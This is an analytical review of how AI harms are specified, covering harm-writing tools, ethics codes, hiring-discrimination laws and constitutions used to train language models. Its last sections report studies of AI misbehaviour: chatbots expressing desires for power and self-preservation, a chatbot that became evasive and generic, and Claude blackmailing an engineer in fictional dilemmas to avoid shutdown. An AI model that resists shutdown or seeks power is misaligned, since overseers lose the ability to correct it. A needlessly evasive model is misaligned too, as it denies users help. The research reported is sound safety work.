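| 38 developers | More | More | Higher |
| 40 designers | More | No significant difference | Higher |
| 37 media professionals | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only the developers proposed significantly more remedies. The statistical evidence for this is modest (p = 0.021), given that the study made nine such comparisons, and participants could repeat remedies listed in the RiskRAG reports. The developers knew the most about AI, so they may have been better at recognising which suggestions would work. Rao and colleagues also argue that the reports made people more cautious. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices, but their confidence did not fall significantly more with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards.

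*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-page summary for readers who may know little about AI. Each row of the card pairs a risk with a way to reduce it and marks who is affected. A later example, for software that helps allocate housing benefits, lists the risk of bias against marginalised communities from past approvals and pairs it with a monthly audit that reports any bias found and how it was fixed. This row specifies a cause and a check, but not which communities are at risk.

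The experiment involved 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Participants read about a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park system that reads number plates, one on a card and the other in a longer report. After each, they wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

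| Participants | Average score with the report | Average score with the card |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Everyone | 2.12 | 3.33 |

The scoring rules roughly separate generic responses from specific ones. An email with a score of 2 mentions a remedy without clearly connecting it to a particular risk, while a score of 3 requires at least two remedies that address specific risks. The average rose from just above 2 to just above 3 with the card, which suggests that people using it connected remedies to risks more often. But the score also covers the description of the system, the recommendation, the risks and the clarity of the writing. Bogucka and colleagues don't report a separate result for remedies, so the improvement could have come mainly from the other parts.

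An email can also score well for discussing specific measures even if the writer recommends none of them. One of their examples, which scored 4, mentions physical shields for the cameras and shorter storage of images, but only to complain that they would cost money and not help much. The raters counted these as remedies the writer had offered.

The longer report contained the same kinds of information as the card, in more detail, so the comparison mainly tested presentation. This matters for Morley and colleagues' claim because people given the risks and remedies still wrote vaguer emails when they had to find that information in a long document. An organisation that receives a generic reply to an exact report might do better to put each risk beside its remedy than to describe the harm in more detail. Some participants, however, found the card too simple for a complex decision.

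### A code of ethics and a news story

These tools try to make people think about particular harms, whereas a professional code gives general instructions. Munn cites an experiment as evidence that such codes fail. In that experiment, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a company. Half learned that the company's culture was based on the code of the ACM, a computing association, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

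Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, many based on questions that real developers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma involved taking code home on a personal hard drive, and another, software that cheats on an official test. The code of ethics made no significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, even among students who had opened the full text or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page.

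The result is weaker evidence against codes of ethics than it first seems. The comparison group also received a reminder about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code added anything to that reminder. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement, such as one in which only one of the 63 students chose to take source code home. The experiment also had too few participants to detect modest effects, and it measured intentions rather than actions. In other fields, several earlier studies had found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others had found no effect.

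The students' answers about the cheating software are more suggestive. After participants had answered the dilemmas, the researchers asked whether any had reminded them of news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced cars' emissions only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 had chosen to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 of the 105 had chosen to build the software.

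This fits the idea that people respond better to an exact account of a harm than to a general rule. The story includes a company, a piece of software, a method of cheating and the consequences. But students were not randomly assigned to know the story. Those who follow the news may be more careful in other ways, and students who had just refused to cheat may have been more likely to mention the scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers connect their own decisions with such cases, as Farsight and RiskRAG do with their incident reports. Farsight's users rated these reports lower than its other features, and some complained that the incidents had little to do with what they were building.

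A better experiment would give one group the code, a second group the story of a similar case, and a third group neither, then present all three with the same dilemmas.

### From a principle to a piece of software

A translational tool starts from a principle and works down towards a particular system, whereas the tools described so far start from the system. Morley and colleagues give the example of the AI ethics framework of Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups. The table shows the principle of justice at each of the framework's four levels.

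| Level | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (making systems understandable and accountable) | Justice |
| 2 | Seven interpretations of the principles | Promote diversity, equality and inclusion |
| 3 | Questions for the company to discuss | Is there a process for finding out whether the product might damage the rights and liberties of individuals or groups? |
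| 4 | Practical tools | Software that looks for bias in data |

The questions on the third level draw on Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, in which people establish norms through open discussion. Members of Digital Catapult's ethics board also advise the companies in person.

A start-up that makes a CV ranker could go through all four levels without learning that the ranker marks women down. It could answer the third-level question by pointing to its review board. The software on the fourth level might show that most past hires were men, but only if somebody chose to check sex. The start-up would also need to know that the problem was the ranker's target, not a shortage of hiring records. Writing out each possible harm in the way AHA! requires, between the third and fourth levels, would give the start-up a better basis for choosing a tool.

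Morley and colleagues are candid about the limits of such tools, although three of the six authors worked for Digital Catapult and a fourth, Floridi, chaired its ethics board. Besides the lack of testing and the habit of using a tool once and forgetting it, they complain that many tools identify a problem without helping to fix it. Software may show that a dataset is biased, for example, but offer little help in correcting it. Other tools may offer a technical fix for a social problem. If the team building a system also chooses the definition of fairness, a good result may show only that the system meets the team's own preferences.

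They also describe almost all the tools they surveyed as either too flexible or too strict. A company can bend a flexible tool to suit what it already does. A strict tool imposes one interpretation of a principle when society may not have agreed on any, and it ignores differences between settings such as hospitals and schools. Rewording a tool to fix this is hard, because any detail that stops a company from evading it may also make it unsuitable elsewhere.

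Morley and colleagues want checks at three points, to stop companies from treating ethics as a single test. A company should ask before building whether it is making the right system, during development whether it is building it in the right way, and after release whether it still works as it should. For the CV ranker, the first check might lead the employer to drop the idea of copying its old decisions, and the last could catch a bias that appeared only after applicants changed how they wrote their CVs.

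### Ethics as a Service

Morley and colleagues took the idea of sharing this work between a company and an independent board from cloud computing. A cloud customer can rent bare computing power and build everything on it, or rent finished software and change almost nothing. A middle option, "platform as a service", gives customers a foundation for building their own programs. The table applies the comparison to ethics.

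| Task | Company decides everything | Ethics as a Service | Outsider decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the ethical code | Company | Board, in discussion with the people affected | Outsider |
| Decide what each principle means for a product | Company | Company, by a process the board sets | Outsider |
| Choose tools | Company | Company, from a list the board has approved | Outsider |
| Audit the result | Company | Board | Outsider |

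The first arrangement is too flexible and the last is too strict. Under the middle arrangement, the maker of a CV ranker might decide that justice requires equal ranks for equivalent CVs and choose the paired test from the board's list, but it would have to explain that choice in public. The board would then audit the company's conduct as well as its product, so an employer who had only deleted names from CVs might have to defend that decision to people with no stake in the sale.

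The proposal assigns responsibilities more clearly than the four-level framework does, but it doesn't require anyone to describe a harm precisely. The board's code consists of principles, which a company could interpret as vaguely as before. Much would depend on how strictly the board enforced its process.

The board is supposed to offer a list of tools proven to work, but Morley and colleagues had found little evidence that any existing tool did. They call for urgent research on this. In 2021 Digital Catapult was piloting part of the arrangement, with its framework, ethics consultations and an advisory board. *Ethics as a Service* gives no results from that pilot and says that it is "yet to be seen" whether the idea works in practice.

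### Whether people suffer less harm

Five years later, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reported in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most methods for evaluating AI systems still lacked evidence that they were usable and effective. In their own method, outside experts interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and examine the data, models and test results. Like Ethics as a Service, it assigns part of the judgement to independent people.

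Kim and colleagues tried the method on two working systems, one that labels documents for a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts. The early results suggest that the method can find problems specific to a system and that people can use it in different organisations. Kim and colleagues did not try to show that a better process causes better results for the people affected, which they say would take long studies across several fields. Like most people in the field, they assume it does.

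The experiments with harm-writing tools also didn't test whether anyone acted on what was written. Farsight helped people list more harms, which is useful only if somebody then acts on them. RiskRAG helped developers write down more remedies, but none of them had to build one, pay for it or persuade a manager to delay a release. The best-supported conclusion is therefore only that a well-designed prompt or summary can improve what people write about an AI system within an hour or so. Whether the improvement lasts until the next project is unknown, because Wang and colleagues tested participants immediately after they used Farsight.

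Researchers could measure harm itself, at least for a system like the CV ranker. They could recruit companies that are building similar rankers and randomly assign some to write out harms with a tool like AHA! and others to receive a general code. Several months later, an outside tester could run the paired test on every ranker and compare the gaps. The tester should also check for harms that nobody wrote down, because a team that concentrates on women's ranks might neglect applicants over 50. Such a trial would be expensive, and companies might be reluctant to join one that could expose discrimination in their products. Some laws now require companies to assess the impact of their AI systems. If regulators varied the form that companies fill in, researchers could have a larger group to study.

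## How laws define the harm of discrimination

An ethics guideline can leave "discriminatory" undefined, but legislators have to define it as something people can prove or inspect, because a judge or an inspector has to decide whether a particular employer broke the law. The legal definitions differ widely, and several of the laws changed in 2025 and 2026.

### Treatment and impact

American employment law recognises two main forms of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer treats someone worse because of their sex, race, age or another protected characteristic. In disparate impact, a seemingly neutral practice hurts one group much more than another, whatever the employer intended. An employer can often defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it. For example, a fire service may test whether applicants can carry heavy equipment, even if fewer women pass.

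*Null Compliance* (2024) mentions the first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically screened out all older applicants. That is disparate treatment, because age was the reason for the rejection. Interview software that garbles speech in some accents is more likely to count as disparate impact, since it processes every recording the same way. Lawyers could argue about which category fits the CV ranker, because it learned to mark down signs that an applicant is a woman without being programmed to.

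Disparate treatment and disparate impact call for different evidence. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents discriminate by using pairs of invented profiles that differ only in the name. A different decision within a pair is evidence of disparate treatment. Detecting disparate impact requires comparing success rates between whole groups. A ranker could pass the first test and fail the second, for instance if it penalises career breaks equally in everyone but more women than men have taken one.

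An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but it did not repeal the statute that lets applicants sue. States, cities and other countries have written their own rules for AI.

| Law | How it describes the harm | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Ratios between groups' selection rates | Publish a yearly audit and notify applicants | In force since July 2023 |
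| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions | Avoid such use and give notice of AI | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado, 2024 act | "Algorithmic discrimination" | Take reasonable care, run a risk programme and assess systems yearly | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 act | No definition of its own | Give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | Starts in January 2027 |
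| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Specific risks of harm to groups that the user of the system identifies | Assess the risks before first use | Original start August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |
| Canada, AI and Data Act | Physical, psychological or economic harm, and "biased output" | Identify and reduce the risks | Lapsed in January 2025 |

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 came closest to reducing discrimination to a formula. It covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Every year an independent auditor must compare the software's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and the employer must publish a summary.

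Suppose the CV ranker sends 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women to the next round, so the selection rates are 40% and 28%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which gives women a ratio of 28/40, or 0.70. That falls short of the four-fifths guideline, which the ranker would meet if it passed 320 women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

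The city law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, and the law contains no guidance on fixing the tool. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant might use the published ratio in a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* points out that this risk gives employers a reason not to publish. The city's fines total at most about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

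### What researchers and auditors found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same CV ranker and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

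Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible, which the law firm DLA Piper describes in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

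Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months for *Auditing the Audits*. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. In an earlier sample, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.80. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it among the 53%. An employer who wants to reassure the public and a critic who wants to alarm it could therefore both quote accurate figures.

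Some of the ratios mean very little. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool passes 40% of men and 360 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.90, but another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women whom the tool rejected, it passed 360 of 1,200 women, and the true ratio was 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown sex or race. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80, but that is unlikely because these applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

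### Harms the ratio misses

Auditors may combine data from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide a disparity completely. For example, women might be selected at a lower rate than men for each of two jobs, yet have the same overall rate because more of them apply for the job that is easier to get.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 of 250 (40%) | 224 of 800 (28%) | 0.70 |
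| Warehouse | 150 of 750 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Combined | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 252 of 1,000 (25.2%) | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of the hiring software company pymetrics, argues for this reason that auditors should analyse each position separately. It also examines systemic rejection, in which the same person is rejected everywhere because many employers use one company's software. An impact ratio can't show this because it compares groups and doesn't follow individuals from one employer to the next.

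*Applied and Filtered* (2026) found hidden disparities at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not significant. But when the researchers examined each stage of the process, they found five disparities, including one in shortlisting for jobs with middling salaries, where the ratio was 0.786. They argue that an audit of the kind New York requires would have judged the system non-discriminatory. A New York auditor only has to report the ratios, but a reader who saw the overall figure would probably have drawn that conclusion.

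The median can also mislead, because equal shares of men and women may score above it even when an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, who are mostly men. Unlike the error rates in the dispute over COMPAS, the ratio also measures who advances without accounting for who was suitable.

The city does not require figures on age or disability, so an audit would miss discrimination against people over 50 even if they had seen the job advertisement. Applicants whose accents the interview software garbles may belong to several racial groups, so the average for each group might not show the harm to them.

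Some harms don't affect who is selected. *AgentFairBench* measures whether an AI agent asks for extra evidence about candidates from some groups, which current New York audits don't examine. If a woman has to supply three more documents than a man to get the same interview, she loses time, but both count as selected. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that regulators concentrate on specified uses and numerical disparities, while stereotyping also happens in everyday interactions. For example, an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman isn't selecting anyone, so there is no selection rate to audit.

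### Colorado's broad definition and its repeal

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) used a general definition instead of a formula. It defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The list of characteristics was much longer than New York's and included age, disability and limited proficiency in English. The act also applied beyond hiring, to education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and government services.

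This wording made clear that both disparate treatment and disparate impact counted, but it did not specify how large a difference was too large. The meaning of "unlawful" depended on other statutes, so an engineer who wanted to know whether a ratio of 0.70 was acceptable would have had to ask a lawyer.

Developers and users of AI systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. An employer also needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment. The assessment had to describe the nature of any such discrimination and the steps taken against it, and this requirement might have produced some exact descriptions of harm. But the employer only had to include what it reasonably knew, and it might have known very little about a vendor's CV ranker.

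The act never took effect, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and asked the legislature to revise it. Legislators postponed the starting date from February to June 2026, and in April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. In May, legislators replaced the act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. New California regulations on automated decisions start the same day, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

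According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the amendment to Colorado's AI law replaces the concept of algorithmic discrimination with notice and disclosure. It also removes the duty of care and the required risk programmes, as the campaign group EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Employers will instead have to tell applicants that they use software covered by the law. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, an employer must explain what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable."

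These responses are mostly generic. The notice would be the same whether the ranker marked down women or confused two applicants' records. A review could still help an individual woman, because the reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply accept the software's output. But a reviewer who sees only her CV can't tell that the ranker places women too low in general, and the act doesn't require anyone to compare groups.

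The 2026 act is more exact about responsibility. A vendor and an employer can both be liable under existing discrimination law, and fault depends on what each did. Neither can generally use a contract to make the other pay for its own discriminatory acts. The act excludes advertising from the decisions it covers, so the advertisement that rarely reaches people over 50 probably falls outside it.

### Europe and Canada

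The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a complete harm statement. Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. They must describe how they will use the system, how often and for how long, and identify the groups of people it is likely to affect. They must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs.

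To answer these questions carefully, an organisation would have to specify the system, the group, the loss and the people who can act. The voluntary tools for writing out harms require much the same, but under the article the organisation must also send the results to a regulator. The article does not explicitly require a comparison or a harm pathway, so an employer might identify women as an affected group, name "discrimination" as the specific risk, and claim to have complied. Whether that is enough will depend on how strictly regulators read the word "specific".

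Most private employers don't have to do the assessment. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city council that hired staff with the CV ranker would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same ranker would not. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

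Canada's proposed AI and Data Act relied more directly on the idea of harm. According to Coleman and colleagues, it classified systems by the level of harm they could do, while the EU's law sets safety requirements according to risk. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, one witness objected that the bill merely listed kinds of harm, such as psychological and economic harm. The witness said there was "no calibration for what harm is really defined as" and no test for it. The witness wanted a test of material harm, so that companies would know when they had to identify and reduce a risk.

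The objection concerns borderline cases. A clumsy interview program might annoy one applicant, while months of automated rejections might leave another depressed. Both have suffered psychologically, and a company needs to know whether it must prevent both kinds of harm. The word "material" would exclude the annoyance but would not settle the many cases in between.

A threshold can also exclude too much. Coleman and colleagues warn that the bill covered economic harm to individuals but not collective risks. If an advertising system shows each person over 50 slightly fewer job advertisements, each one's loss may be too small to count as material, even though the group's total loss is large. The bill did have a separate term for unjustified discrimination, "biased output". The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and no court interpreted "harm" or "biased output".

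### Exact rules and broad standards

Lawyers call a requirement such as "publish the impact ratio every year" a rule because its content is fixed in advance. "Take reasonable care" is a standard, so someone has to work out later what it required in a particular case.

People can check whether an employer followed a rule. Because the law lists what a published audit must contain, the state auditors could show that the city had missed problems. Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate the ratios because the formula is public. A few pages on an employer's website would not have let outsiders judge whether it had met Colorado's "reasonable care" standard.

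But companies can satisfy an exact rule in form only. An audit based on random scores can still contain all the required columns. An employer can also avoid the New York law by giving the ranking tool slightly less formal weight, even if recruiters still follow its advice.

An exact formula doesn't remove the need for judgement either. The city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Auditors even disagreed about the arithmetic. No impact ratio should exceed 1, because each group is compared with the most successful one, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1.

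A standard can cover harms that legislators didn't foresee. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A court could apply that ban to an AI agent that demands extra documents from some groups, whereas New York would probably have to amend its audit rules to cover the same conduct.

The drawback is uncertainty. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes earlier fears that lawyers would exploit alleged ambiguities in the 2024 act, although the act gave individuals no right to sue. The replacement has drawn similar complaints. Colorado's Department of Law has indicated that it will initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf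 of the US Chamber of Commerce that the department neither defined this phrase nor gave examples. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve more months, a delay that would benefit the businesses it represents. Its objection is still fair, because a company can't plan around a phrase that officials may interpret differently next year. EPIC and two other groups asked the department for stronger rules.

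Legislators can combine a standard with a rule. In federal employment law, the four-fifths guideline, which compares groups' selection rates, is only a rule of thumb within a broad ban on discrimination. Officials have a reason to investigate if the ratio is 0.70, but the employer may be able to justify it. An employer who rejected a woman because of her sex isn't protected by a ratio of 0.90. Employers therefore gain less by manipulating the ratio than they would if it decided the case.

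Under Colorado's 2024 act, courts would have presumed that a company took reasonable care if it had carried out the duties listed in the act, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Most of those duties were procedures, such as running a risk programme, completing assessments and sending notices. An employer could have carried out all of them, and so gained the presumption, without ever running a paired test on its CV ranker.

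## General and specific harm rules in training AI models

Legislators who want to compare an exact rule with a broad standard may wait years for results, and much else changes in the meantime. Companies that train AI models can make the comparison much faster. They write down how a model should behave and which harms it should avoid, then train the model on that text. Researchers can train two copies of a model on differently worded rules, keep the rest of the training the same, and see how the copies differ.

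Developers call such a text a constitution or a model specification. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the 20,000-word constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the constitution in several stages of training, but acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's answers might not always live up to it.

### From a written principle to training feedback

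Much of the research uses versions of Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that won't help employers discriminate. The main steps are:

1. The developer collects questions that might draw out bad answers, such as a request to word a job advertisement so that older people won't apply.
2. A language model writes two answers to each question.
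3. Another model receives the question, both answers and a principle picked at random from the list, and estimates which answer fits the principle better.
4. The developer uses thousands of these comparisons to train a preference model, a program that can score any answer.
5. The developer trains the chatbot by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, to write answers that score highly.

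The wording of a principle matters most when the judging model compares the answers. An advertisement for "digital natives" doesn't explicitly exclude anyone. If the principle is only "avoid discrimination", the judging model has to decide whether "digital natives" is discriminatory, and its decision becomes part of the chatbot's training. A principle that mentioned coded references to age would leave the judging model less to decide.

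### One broad principle against a detailed list

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a model needs a list of specific harms. They chose five worrying traits a chatbot might express: desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They trained one preference model on targeted principles, four for each trait, and another on nine wordings of a single idea, that an AI system should do what is best for humanity. In the strictest comparison, both models learned from the same questions and answers, so only the principles differed.

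The researchers then gave the preference models about 1,000 questions on each of nine related behaviours and checked whether they scored the harmless answer above the risky one. For some behaviours, the broad principle did nearly as well as the targeted ones. It did worst on the desire for an identity, where the model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this behaviour is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

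The broad principle also seemed to work only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The targeted principles worked best at that size too, but a model with 52 billion parameters could use them to recognise some of the simpler behaviours. A vague instruction may therefore be enough for a reader who already knows a lot about the harm. This fits Morley and colleagues' idea that understanding matters, but it also means vague wording doesn't always prevent a specific response.

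One chatbot in the study, trained on the broad principle without any human judgments of helpfulness, gradually became evasive and gave generic responses. It recommended consulting human experts both to a user who asked about protecting something essential for survival and to one who asked about an AI system's right to an identity. Vague wording can't be the whole explanation, because a second chatbot trained on the same principle plus judgments of helpfulness didn't become evasive. People comparing the chatbots' answers rated the second one nearly as harmless as a chatbot trained on principles aimed at specific harms.

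These were 2023 models, and the study measured what they wrote rather than what they would do with access to other software. Kundu and colleagues concluded that both kinds of principle are useful, since a detailed list still gives finer control over particular harms. They also saw a "potentially huge problem" in developers leaving the AI system to interpret the broad principle. Its interpretation depends on its training data and is likely to vary with language and era. The researchers didn't know whether the principle would reduce discrimination or perpetuate it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that developers may find it hard to detect such bias before people use the system. With a detailed list, critics can at least read the entries and object to them.

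### What a list of principles leaves undecided

Developers also train models on the choices of human annotators, who read two answers and pick the better one, often with few instructions. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how many of these choices a list of principles could settle. They used 21 principles from a project on writing a constitution with public input, and two public collections of paired answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the answers in each pair on one principle at a time, to determine which followed it better or whether there was no clear difference.

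The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either. Even when the principles agreed on an answer, the annotators picked the other one 28.9% of the time in one collection. In the second collection, they did so 14–20% of the time, depending on whether they were judging helpfulness, safety or overall quality.

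Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is harsh because the annotators had not received the 21 principles. GPT-4o also had to use judgment to apply a principle such as "reject cruelty". When the researchers tested it as an annotator, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but the test largely compared its choices with its own earlier readings. The human figures do show that a developer can't assume annotators reward responses that follow a published list of principles.

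When principles in the first collection conflicted, the annotators tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to free speech, obedience and helpfulness. No principle took priority every time. The ranking partly reflects the collection's purpose, which was to teach models to avoid harm. Annotators with another task might have ranked the same principles differently.

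More specific principles would not necessarily settle more cases. Buyl and colleagues expect them to conflict less often but also to apply less often, which would leave more choices without any guidance. The researchers based this prediction on reasoning and did not test it.

### Looking for gaps in a long specification

OpenAI's model specification is much more detailed than a list of 21 principles, and it includes examples of good and bad answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for weak points in the specification by finding requests that different models handle differently. Models trained on the same clear text should behave alike, so disagreement may be a sign that the text is unclear.

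The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They paired values at random and had language models write requests that put each pair in conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 such requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the scores diverged widely on more than 70,000 requests.

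Zhang and colleagues then checked whether five OpenAI models followed the April 2025 version of OpenAI's specification. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests of each kind. An answer that the judges found ambiguous counts as a failure.

| Requests | All five models complied | At least one failed | All five failed |
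|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Wide disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Wide disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. When the researchers sorted requests more finely by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, all five failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

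Difficult requests could produce both disagreement and failures even if the specification were clear, so these figures alone don't prove that its wording is the cause. The researchers also read individual cases, which are better evidence. The specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid helping with dangerous activities. If a request is probably legitimate but possibly dangerous, a model can therefore breach the specification however it responds.

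In other cases, the specification relied on a contested idea or lacked a detail. Under the specification, models should take an objective point of view. When two models advised a business on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one emphasised social equity and the other the market, and the judges faulted both. When a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges found all these answers compliant because the specification included no grounds for preferring the more helpful ones.

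The judges also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For instance, they disagreed about whether an educational explanation of how banks assess loans needed a warning that it wasn't professional financial advice.

### A rule about discrimination

A rule on discrimination caused even more disagreement in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five language models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the discrimination rule, which requires an answer to clearly recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and "protection against discrimination",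 this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

Part of the problem is probably that the rule doesn't specify when it applies. An answer about repairing a spreadsheet doesn't recognise anyone's right to equality, so one judge could call it a breach while another sees nothing wrong. He et al. may have made this worse by turning rules that helped a model choose the better of two answers into requirements that every answer must meet.

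The judges usually agreed more when the researchers told them how to interpret a rule, using methods from law such as reading it narrowly or broadly. Rewriting ambiguous rules also made judgments more consistent. But consistent judgments can still be wrong. For example, five models could all define "discrimination" so narrowly that it excluded software that rarely shows a job advertisement to people over 50.

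### Training on cases and on reasons

Exact rules, by contrast, can fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's constitution that rules "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgment can adapt to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this view. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests after different kinds of extra training.

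| Extra training material | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

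Examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that also gave the reasons for it. Advice to users was the most efficient training material, although it resembled the tests least. In these examples, the user had to make the difficult decision and the model only gave advice. This material also improved the results of a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have thought the model much safer than it was.

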